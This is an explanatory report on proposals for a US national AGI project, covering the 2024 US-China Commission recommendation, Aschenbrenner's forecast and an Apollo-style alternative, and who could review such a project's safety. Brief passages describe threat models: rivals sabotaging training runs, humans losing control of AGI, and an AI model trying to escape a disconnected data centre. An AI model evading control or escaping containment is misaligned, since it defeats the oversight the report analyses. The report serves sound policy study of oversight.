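# How Proposals for National AGI Projects Handle Safety Review and Outside Scrutiny

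## What a national AGI project is and who could check one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Private companies are trying to build it, most prominently OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A national AGI project would put a state in charge of that effort, whether through a government laboratory, a merger of the companies or defence contracts. Since 2023, officials, researchers and politicians, most of them American, have called for such a project or predicted one. People usually call it a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

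Most of the argument about national AGI projects concerns reaching AGI before China does and stopping spies from stealing it. Safety review gets less attention. Someone has to examine whether a model is safe to train further, use or release, and a secret state project would change who can do this.

### What people mean by the phrase

In AI policy, "Manhattan Project" is used to mean rather different things. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects some of the official uses. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first. A few months later Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", which describes a contest already under way and run mostly by private firms. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's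 *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, wants the government to build models larger than companies can yet afford, so that it learns what such models can do before companies build them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives a fuller description. In its scenario, the US government takes increasingly direct control of AI development at home, tries to hold other countries back, and races to build systems far smarter than human experts, possibly to gain a decisive military advantage over everyone else. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI (the most advanced systems), and they describe the project in order to warn against it. They think the government may well try it anyway. They object that a rushed project leaves little time for caution and makes problems harder to notice, which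 bears directly on safety review.

### What the comparison rests on

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites the original Manhattan Project, which it says employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a determined state can keep a very large project secret. Barnett and Scher put its cost in the peak years at about half a percent of US GDP, a similar share to the Apollo moon programme. Half a percent of US GDP today would be about $150 billion a year.

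Most members of Congress knew less about the atomic bomb than Stalin did. The public learned of the project on August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Soviet intelligence had known for years, through spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory. Congress paid for the project through budget lines with vague names, and in 1944 War Secretary Henry Stimson and his colleagues briefed just enough congressional leaders to keep the project funded. As a senator, Truman ran a committee that investigated waste in war spending. In 1943 he dropped an inquiry into the project's plants because Stimson asked him to, and he got a full account only after he became president.

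The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on the starting point, because in 1942 there was no atomic industry for the government to take over. AI already has an industry, so any state project has to decide what to do about the companies. *Soft Nationalization*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, puts the industry's private funding at more than $1 trillion.

### The forms state control could take

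The most literal form of a national AGI project is a government laboratory, where the state employs the researchers, owns the computers and holds the model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Hausenloy and colleagues want an international laboratory of this kind, on a single guarded site that would be the only place in the world allowed to train the most advanced systems. The wartime precedent, the Manhattan Project, relied on private companies more than people tend to remember. Poneman (2024), in *Putting [the Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, points out that President Roosevelt knew the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity, and so enlisted large industrial companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide to do the work.

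A merger would start from the existing labs. Barnett and Scher's scenario covers both centralizing all frontier development in the country and backing one developer. Either would leave fewer rivals with a motive to point out each other's mistakes.

*Soft Nationalization* argues against expecting a full government takeover of the labs. Several of them belong to corporations that are worth more than $1 trillion each and depend on the labs for their long-term plans, and shareholders would fight a takeover. Many versions of full nationalization would also have to include the chipmaker Nvidia, worth $3 trillion when the post appeared. The post predicts that the government will instead use policy levers one at a time, and lists thirteen sets of them, from oversight of daily operations to controls on research, staff and customers. One commenter, Akash, objected that the obstacles to a takeover matter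 if the government sees AI as a normal technology, but that a government badly frightened of superintelligence would find a way around them. The reply was that ownership and control are different, and that Washington can control the military and cyber uses it cares about without owning a lab.

The reply seems right but incomplete. It matters for outside scrutiny because some of the levers limit what a lab may publish and what its staff may say, so a lab could remain formally private and still become closed to outsiders.

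Contracts look like the mildest form, since the government pays for a result and the company keeps its management and its other customers. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that a forecasting exercise found a second Manhattan Project infeasible. It proposes a partnership like the one that sped up COVID-19 vaccines, with the government supplying security against foreign spies. But a large customer can change the terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all his department's AI contracts include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days. This conflicted with Anthropic's contract, which barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

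Hegseth then threatened compulsion under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, so a president cannot use the Act to seize a lab. The three remaining parts are Title I (commands to industry), Title III (money to expand production) and Title VII (which includes a power to demand information).

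Title I lets the government require a company to fill government orders before any others, and agencies do this regularly. It also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him "allocate" materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and the courts have hardly tested it.

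According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), a senior defence official said the idea was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Rozenshtein separates two demands that could fit this description:

- The Pentagon could ask for Claude as it stands, minus the contract terms that forbid certain uses. The government would call this the same product on new terms. Anthropic would call it a product it sells to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government.
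- The Pentagon could order Anthropic to retrain Claude with the safeguards stripped out. That looks much more like a new product, which the Act does not clearly let a president demand, and it raises free-speech questions that no court has settled.

Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, so long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

Before the next president's defence secretary used the Act to threaten the labs' safeguards, President Biden had used it to get safety findings from them. His 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, relied on Title VII to make companies report on their training runs and on red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

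The Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains. They lapsed briefly in autumn 2025, and Taxpayers for Common Sense gives September 2026 as the latest expiry date. In October the administration was still announcing awards under the Act for pipelines and power lines, from a fund that stays open until September 2027, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Officials can also pressure labs without the Act. In The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael, a senior defence official, promises to use export controls and other executive tools against labs that refuse to work with the government.

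Under public shareholding, the state, or the public through a fund, owns part of a lab without necessarily running it. The idea has support from the left and, more surprisingly, from President Trump, who said in June 2026 that "you make them a partnership in this revolution". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, compares this remark with Senator Bernie Sanders's position. Shareholders normally get votes and dividends, but access to safety tests depends on the terms of the deal.

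### How American secrecy works

Classification is the legal restriction of information to people who have government clearance and need the information for their work. Presidents set most of the rules by executive order. President Obama's 2009 order defines three levels by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for "damage," Secret for "serious damage," and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage." The order applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. It therefore doesn't cover a private lab's own research until the lab starts working for the government, which can happen through a contract, without nationalization.

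The same order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the people who apply that rule often work for the agency that would be embarrassed.

The law is stricter for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Barnett and Scher list this doctrine among the precedents worth studying for AI, along with the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government block the publication of a patent application.

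A security clearance is a government agency's decision, after a background check, that a person may see classified information. Applicants disclose their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past addresses, and investigators check the answers. With few exceptions, only US citizens qualify, which would rule out many AI researchers. Getting a clearance can take months.

People with a clearance also need a work reason to see each particular file at their clearance level, and agencies divide the most sensitive programmes into compartments with their own access lists. People read such material in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a secured room or building where phones are not allowed. They sign an agreement not to disclose what they learn, must submit related writing for government approval before publishing it, and risk prison if they leak.

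The government can revoke an independent evaluator's security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and left the decision largely to the executive branch. A cleared evaluator of a national project would therefore depend on the same branch that runs the project for continued access.

Members of Congress and inspectors general have more dependable access. Members of Congress get it by virtue of their office, without a background check, though agencies still have considerable say over what they brief and to whom. Inspectors general, who work inside US agencies, audit them and report to Congress, can also read classified files. Neither group usually includes people who know how to test an AI model.

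### Who checks the labs today

Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company likewise decides alone whether to release a model that could harm millions. In late 2026, a few groups of people review these release decisions, and a national project would either replace them or have to give them a role.

The companies' own safety teams have the most access. They can test a model while it trains, with its safeguards off, and read internal records. They publish much of what they find in "system cards", long documents that accompany a new model, but management decides what the cards include and whether to release the model.

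METR, a research nonprofit in California, evaluates frontier models under agreements with their developers that give it varying access. For its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, it received some of the model's reasoning records and answers to questions about training. It disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. In 2026 it worked from internal data at Anthropic, which redacted part of the evidence. METR writes its own conclusions, and readers can at least learn from METR that some information is missing.

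Two government bodies also test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department and gets early access to American models by agreement with the companies. It can also test any model whose weights are public, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. In late 2024, CAISI, then under another name, and the UK institute published joint results on unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. As government bodies, both can handle classified material, which helps with questions about weapons but limits what they can publish.

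These reviewers differ on five questions that also apply to a state project: who reviews, what access they have, whom they are independent of, what power they have to stop work, and how free they are to publish, including conclusions the developer dislikes. Access matters because a reviewer who can only type questions into a finished model will miss things that one with the weights and training records would find. On independence, CAISI is independent of OpenAI but not of the president, which matters a great deal only once the government, rather than OpenAI, builds the model.

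| Who reviews | Access | Independent of | Power to stop work | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | Widest, including models in training | Nobody outside the company | They advise; executives decide | What management approves |
| METR | What each developer agrees to | The developer's management, though it needs their consent for access | None | Its own reports, within confidentiality terms |
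| CAISI | Unreleased models by agreement; public ones freely | The companies, but not the US administration | None of its own | What the Commerce Department releases |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased models by agreement; public ones freely | The companies and the US government, but not the British one | None | Its own reports, with sensitive detail held back |

None of the outside reviewers in the table can halt a training run, and nearly all early access depends on the companies' consent. This is an unimpressive baseline, but it does include several reviewers who answer to different people, and some of these reviewers can disagree in public.

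### Review inside a project and review by outsiders

A secret project could have excellent safety review. It could hire hundreds of cleared specialists and give them the weights and the training records, and its director could promise to stop when they object. This might well be better than the review private labs get now. External evaluation is review by people who neither work for the developer nor answer to its leaders. Outside scrutiny is broader still and includes scrutiny by legislatures, courts, auditors, the press and the public.

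Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up classified tests of what private AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before anyone else outside the company gets them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves no outside experts in a position to catch errors. Liu would add federally funded research centres as assessors. They already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

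Outsiders can't see much of the procedure either. On August 3, the White House said it had finalized its voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The testing may be excellent, but people without a clearance can't judge it.

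Companies own the models for now, so METR or the British institute can test a model that has already been tested and publish a different result. In a national project, the government would both build and test the model, and anyone else who wanted to test it would need the government's permission.

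## The 2024 US-China Commission recommendation

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an official advisory body, asked Congress to fund a project to race to AGI. The commission listed this first among its recommendations for the year, and later writers on a "Manhattan Project for AI" often start from it. The recommendation is about 130 words long and does not address the safety of the system that the project would build.

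### How the Commission made it

Congress created the Commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner who spent two decades as a congressional aide, explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress wanted to monitor both China and the executive branch. The leaders of both parties in the House and Senate choose the 12 members, who hold hearings, receive briefings and publish a report of about 800 pages each year, but can't spend money or regulate anyone. Their legal mandate is to report on what economic ties with China mean for national security, which doesn't obviously include the safety of American AI systems.

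USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) drew on six public hearings and 59 expert witnesses. It makes 32 recommendations and marks ten as the most important, with the AGI project at the top. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report as a whole, so the vote doesn't show how much each of them wanted an AGI project.

The idea seems to have come from Kuiken. He told Axios in February 2025 that he had urged his colleagues to act on the assumption that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than anyone thought. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leland Miller, another commissioner, describes a stricter routine in which the members set the agenda and the staff commonly tell them when the evidence won't support a claim.

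### What the Commission asked for

The Commission wants Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It did not ask for the secrecy or army control that the name suggests. Kuiken explained the comparison in terms of procurement, telling Axios that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had both worked through contracts with industry. The labs would presumably stay in private hands.

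"Racing" means reaching AGI before China, but "acquiring" is vaguer. Kuiken said he would rather the US government had this capability than the Chinese government, which suggests that the US government would end up with an AGI of its own. A contract could give the government the model weights, or it could leave them with the company and give the government a right to use the model. The Commission didn't say which it meant, and the choice matters for external evaluation because whoever holds the weights can let an evaluator in or refuse.

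The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are two different thresholds. A system could match ordinary people at everything and still be worse at physics than the best physicist. A project that aimed to surpass the sharpest minds would keep training its systems long after they had matched everyone else, and a safety reviewer would want to know where it should stop.

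The Commission then listed two specific actions for Congress, one of which is to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally approves spending a year at a time, and agencies need special permission to commit to purchases over several years. Companies like long contracts because data centres take years to build and longer to pay off. But the yearly budget gives members of Congress their most regular chance to question officials about a programme and cut its funding, and cancelling a long contract early usually means compensating the company. Congress could make up for the weaker oversight by attaching conditions, such as a safety test before each payment, but the Commission didn't suggest any.

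The other action is for the defence secretary to give the project a "DX rating" under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules through which the government uses Title I of the Defense Production Act. Officials can rate a government order DO or DX. A company must put both kinds ahead of its commercial orders, and DX orders ahead of DO orders. It passes the rating on to its suppliers, who must give the order the same priority. Only the defence secretary or the deputy secretary can assign DX, and they keep it for programmes of the highest national urgency. In 2007 the Pentagon gave it to the armoured trucks that protected soldiers in Iraq from roadside bombs.

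The rating gives AI programmes priority for resources but no money, which Congress would have to provide separately. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, described it as giving them both top funding and resources. An AGI project would mainly need priority for advanced chips, along with power equipment and other parts for data centres. If Nvidia had to serve the project first, all other customers would wait longer, including the universities and nonprofits that study AI models from outside.

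The wording is also a little odd, because the Commission wanted the rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", whereas the Pentagon normally rates a named programme. DX orders rank equally with one another, so the rating would do little to put the project first if half the AI industry had it.

### Who would check the project

The Commission did not say who would review the project, what reviewers could see or publish, whom they would be independent of, or whether they could stop the work. It proposed no safety test or condition for pausing. It also proposed no classification rules, clearances or security standards for the labs, although it complained in its technology chapter that China has long acquired American technology by legal and illegal means.

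As written, the recommendation would allow METR and CAISI to keep testing a contractor's models under their current agreements, but it would give them no protection if a Pentagon contract ended those agreements.

The technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), has more on both safety and secrecy. It treats AI safety mainly as a diplomatic issue. China attended the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that month to hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, and officials from both countries met privately in Geneva in May 2024. The Commission calls China's engagement "surface-level" and objects that China won't make firm commitments to limit military AI.

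The chapter comes closest to addressing secrecy when it compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The Commission reports the usual arguments that open models are easier for outsiders to examine for bias and security risks, while closed ones are easier to protect against abuse. It considers it key to competition with China that Chinese companies can build on open American models, whereas OpenAI was able to cut off China's access to its services in July 2024. This is a reason not to publish weights, but not much of a reason to keep evaluators out, since METR and the government institutes already test closed models.

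The chapter also describes China's government review of AI models in some detail. China's internet regulator makes companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers. Companies must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The Commission considers these rules a handicap for Chinese AI. That is a fair judgement of the censorship, but the commissioners don't consider in the chapter whether a review without the politics would help an American project.

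The Commission reports that experts in both countries think military AI could speed up a crisis by encouraging hasty decisions. They also worry that an adversary could corrupt the data military systems rely on. The Commission presents these as reasons Chinese leaders might hesitate to trust AI with high-stakes military judgements. An American government with an AGI would have the same reasons to hesitate.

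The February 2024 hearing on emerging technologies, which fed into the chapter, also focused on China. Commissioners Michael Wessel and Jacob Helberg chaired it. *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records that a CSET witness discussed Chinese AI investment, the institutions behind it and how China governs AI.

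### Delegation or indifference

When Axios asked what the project would involve, Kuiken talked about contracts and then said, "We sort of left that to the executive branch." This defence is partly reasonable, because advisory bodies often set a goal and leave the planning to agencies, and readers wouldn't expect a testing protocol in 130 words. Kuiken also describes the commissioners as coming from Congress, security and economic policy, so they weren't the obvious people to write one.

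The AGI recommendation gives nobody in particular the power to withdraw an unsafe system, though other items among the ten key recommendations show that the Commission could include a check in a short text. It asked for the health department to approve Chinese involvement in biotechnology companies in advance and to keep overseeing it. It asked export officials to send Congress the details of certain licences within 30 days. It also wanted the Consumer Product Safety Commission to have the power to order recalls of dangerous Chinese goods when the seller doesn't respond.

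All of these checks concern Chinese companies or trade with China. This fits the Commission's mandate, but it also suggests that the commissioners saw China as the source of danger. The Axios interview gives the same impression. Asked about the worry that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that most people would rather see it in the hands of the American government than the Chinese one, which didn't address whether anyone could control it. He did add that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront.

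Axios also asked whether a race to AGI called for stronger regulation. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, thought the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation in this field. He said he would be more concerned if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

The Commission delegated the project's design to the executive branch, but "delegation" is a generous word for how it handled safety. It could have left the details to that branch and still asked for a report to Congress or an outside review. It asked for neither, so the branch running the project would also decide whether anyone checked its work.

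### Was China racing?

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the recommendation on the day it came out. Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found that AGI appeared in the report only where the Commission recommended that the United States build it. China's 2017 AI plan set a goal of world leadership by 2030, but its target for the size of the industry was close to ordinary market forecasts, and Lovely thought this looked more like industrial policy than a rush to build superintelligence.

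The Commission's own chapter also gives Helberg little support. It says the United States led in most of the building blocks of AI, and it cites Alibaba's chairman, who said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind.

Lovely also found basic mistakes. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. It calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model" and includes a garbled line about AI models that "transmit algorithms into text".

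One reader objected that people can get such details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously, and added that a public plan from 2017 reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately want now. Lovely answered that anyone who knew the subject would have caught the errors in a draft, and that the Commission's failure to produce evidence of a race was fairly good evidence that there wasn't one.

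The errors make it less likely that someone with technical training went through the text and chose to leave safety out, though they don't refute the case for AGI.

Kuiken more or less concedes Lovely's point about China's intentions by arguing for action without waiting for proof. The commissioners receive classified briefings, so they might have known more than they published. But a commissioner with secret proof of a Chinese race would hardly have needed to warn his colleagues that the intelligence agencies might miss it. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with a strong model in January 2025, which supports Kuiken's warning about surprises. The model showed that Chinese labs were closer than people had thought, but not that the Chinese state was running an AGI project.

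### A project that China could see

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) argues that a race would be a mistake even if China wanted one. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, wrote the paper. They think AI will be central to national power, but they reject a Manhattan Project to develop it.

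Hendrycks and his co-authors first object that the government couldn't hide the project. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can photograph, and a large staff, which spies can approach. Rivals would have two reasons to interfere. If the project succeeded, the United States could dominate them, and if the Americans lost control of the system, everyone would suffer. Rivals could start with espionage and cyberattacks that quietly ruin training runs, and go as far as bombing the data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

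A supporter of the Commission could reply that private labs also have huge data centres, so China already has something to attack and the government may as well defend it. Sabotage also requires good information, and a satellite can show how big a data centre is but not how close the model inside is to AGI. A rival might therefore act too late, or attack a project that posed no threat. This makes the standoff less stable than the nuclear one, which weakens the theory and makes a race more dangerous.

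If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about rivals' motives, outside scrutiny has a use that the Commission didn't consider. A government that fears an American accident might be less inclined to attack if outsiders could confirm that the project's safety tests were sound. Even a good secret review wouldn't reassure the Chinese government. But outside review wouldn't reduce the fear of domination, and good results might increase it by showing that the system works.

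### Apollo as the alternative

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agree with the Commission that the United States should lead in AGI and want a huge national programme too. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat who works at the think tank RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They would model the programme on Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project, which was a classified military effort to build one weapon. Apollo cost about as much, but it was public and civilian-led, and it produced technology with many uses.

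They expect AGI to be useful almost everywhere, as electricity is, so they think the country that spreads it through its economy will gain the most. They argue that secrecy would slow this spread, concentrate power in a few hands and make the public suspicious. They cite nuclear power as a warning. They say it has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but it lost the public's trust because people associated it with nuclear weapons and feared radiation. They also doubt that the United States would win a contest of giant construction projects against China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.

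Chessen and Martell's programme would invest heavily in safety and security research. The government would work with companies to test models rigorously for national security threats, and would protect the most expensive models from theft and manipulation. One reason they give is that a serious accident would destroy public trust and slow adoption. They also want careful diplomacy so that the programme doesn't set off a military race with China. But they don't say who would run the tests, whether the testers could stop the work or whether the public would see the results.

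Apollo's history gives some idea of what openness can do. In January 1967, a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts. NASA set up the investigating board and staffed it largely with its own people, so the board was hardly independent. But it published its findings, and the Senate held hearings. At the hearings, Senator Walter Mondale brought up an earlier internal review that NASA's leaders had not shared with Congress, which had criticized the spacecraft's main contractor. If the programme had been classified, Mondale might never have heard of that review.

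The Commission's objection to open models, that Chinese labs would benefit too, also applies to an open programme. Chessen and Martell reply that knowledge of how to build these systems has spread too widely since 2017 for anyone to keep it secret. This is more convincing for general methods than for the weights of a particular model, which they also want to protect. A programme can protect its weights and still publish its safety tests.

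### What the nuclear comparison misses

A race would reduce the time and space that Gibbons argues the government needs to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

She also points out that launching a nuclear weapon can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a released AI model does its harm later, when people use it for attacks or fraud. Nuclear weapons have no real equivalent of releasing a powerful tool to the public.

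Much outside testing now happens because a company is about to release a model. A government that had "acquired" AGI through the Commission's project might never release it, and might use it privately for defence, intelligence or further AI research. The public would then have less opportunity to misuse the model, but no upcoming release would prompt outside testing. The remaining dangers, such as loss of control or abuse by officials, would arise inside the project, where outsiders would find them hardest to see.

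Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's sole authority to order a nuclear first strike. An AGI project in the executive branch could give the president the final say over AGI as well.

### What happened to the idea

Congress did not set up the recommended programme. When Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios in February 2025, Congress was busy with a budget bill. It took a much smaller step in its defence bill for fiscal year 2026, telling the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study the path to AGI. The nearest thing to a national AI project, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, came from an executive order.

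Commission ideas can take a while to become law. Kuiken cites the BIOSECURE Act, aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies, which he says began as a Commission idea. Congress passed a version of it in December 2025.

The ten key recommendations in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) no longer include an AGI project. The main technology goal was "Quantum First", which calls for the US to lead by 2030 in using quantum computers for cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with that goal. On AI, the Commission concentrated on chips, and proposed that Chinese customers rent access to certain advanced American chips through the cloud instead of buying them.

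The commissioners also planned the quantum goal more carefully. They visited technology companies and universities in southern California to learn about the field, whereas their official trips in 2024 had been to Taiwan, Japan and US military commands. They set a date for the goal, specified where they wanted results and proposed a new institute for quantum software. Four of the 12 members had changed since the 2024 report. Both chairs of the technology hearing, Helberg and Wessel, had left, but Kuiken was still a member.

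One of the Commission's ten key recommendations for 2025 deals with "advanced technology competition" between the United States and China, and it appears only in a classified annex. The Commission may have returned to AGI there, but the recommendation could also concern other kinds of AI, quantum computing or something else, and people without a clearance can't find out.

The Commission still uses its 2024 definition of AGI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a March research paper on Chinese open models, repeats it in a list of key AI concepts. The Commission published its next annual report on November 18, 2026, with 30 recommendations, including ten key ones, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The list of topics for the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) includes "the AI tech stack" (the layers of hardware and software behind AI) but doesn't mention AGI.

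## Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project

In June 2024, five months before the Commission asked Congress for an AGI project, Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay predicting that the US government would have one by 2027 or 2028. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him that spring, by his account after he sent the board a memo about security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to build a government AGI project, credits him with taking the idea from Silicon Valley into the mainstream.

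Aschenbrenner takes safety much more seriously than the Commission did. He describes in detail how to guard a project and test its models, but says much less about who would oversee the people running it.

### From trend lines to a state project

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) gets his dates by extending trends. He estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows about threefold a year, and that better algorithms add a similar gain. Labs also keep removing obvious handicaps, for example by giving models tools. He compares GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high school student. Another jump of that size by 2027 could mean AGI. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that the assumptions behind this date needed more scrutiny.

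Progress would then speed up in what Aschenbrenner calls an intelligence explosion. Once AI can do an AI researcher's job, a lab could use hundreds of millions of copies to improve AI, and the improved systems would do the research even faster. He thinks this could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year and produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

In *The Project*, his chapter on the state's role, Aschenbrenner expects Washington to react to AI as it did to Covid-19. In early March 2020 few officials took the virus seriously, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. With AI, the shock might be a model that helps a novice make a bioweapon or hacks critical systems, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs. Around 2026 or 2027, frightened officials would ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. By 2028 at the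 latest, a few hundred researchers would have moved to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the government to run an AGI project well. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and the full bomb programme didn't start until December 1941.

He also doubts that the military would employ the researchers directly. He thinks the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's, perhaps through a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. The labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks).

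### A forecast that is also a recommendation

Aschenbrenner both predicts a government AGI project and recommends one. He writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", arguing that no government will leave superintelligence to a start-up if it determines who wins wars. But the same chapter calls a state project the only sane option and says an early start would be better than a late one.

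Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, calls the account "performative", arguing that describing AI as a contest between nations makes such a contest more likely. Deogin would rather treat AI as a danger to all of humanity. Aschenbrenner's essay may have had some of the effect Deogin describes, since the Commission made its recommendation a few months later, but Kuiken gives other reasons for the recommendation.

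Because Aschenbrenner presents his forecast as "descriptive", he also has less obligation to say how the project would be run than someone proposing it would have. He calls the details "a story for another day".

### Why he says security requires the state

Aschenbrenner fears that spies will steal model weights. He worries just as much about algorithmic secrets, the technical ideas that make training more efficient, because a researcher could pass one on in a conversation. He thinks Google DeepMind may have the best security of the labs, but he points out in the essay's security chapter that it rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives some chance against the most capable states.

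He argues that no company could close this gap alone. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China, if it made stealing the weights its top priority, would probably succeed even if a private company did everything it could to protect them. The expert thought it would take more or less a government project to get the odds below 10%. Only the government can threaten leakers with prison, and it has the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the people who run the clearance system.

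Aschenbrenner says he can't give a full specification, but he expects at least the following:

- Staff would need extreme vetting and security clearances. They would face regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave".
- All researchers would work in a SCIF, with rigid limits on what each of them could know.
- Data centres would have no connection to outside networks, and would have guards and fortifications like those of the most secure military bases. This would apply to the computers that run finished models as well as those that train them.
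- Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the project would inspect its whole hardware supply chain.
- The NSA "or similar" would keep trying to break in, to find weaknesses.

The only outside testers on the list are the NSA's, and they would test whether the model could be stolen, not whether it was dangerous.

The argument shows that labs need government help with security, but not quite that they need a government project. The US government already clears the staff of private defence contractors and helps protect their secrets without running the companies. Some people in the industry are also trying to strengthen security privately. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, a speaker describes a task force of around 40 people from across the industry that wants US labs to have the option of "security level 5" within three years. Level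 5, the highest on a scale from RAND, is meant to withstand the most capable states.

Aschenbrenner has a good safety argument for this secrecy. If the United States is a year or two ahead, it can spend six months of that lead on making superintelligence safe, but with a lead of a month or two it can't. A data centre cut off from the internet also helps to contain a model that tries to escape. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop a state would slow safety research a lot. Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research generally, but would rather have 90% of the speed and keep the results. Whether secrecy improves safety overall depends on whether the project spends its lead on safety.

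### The three-month delay

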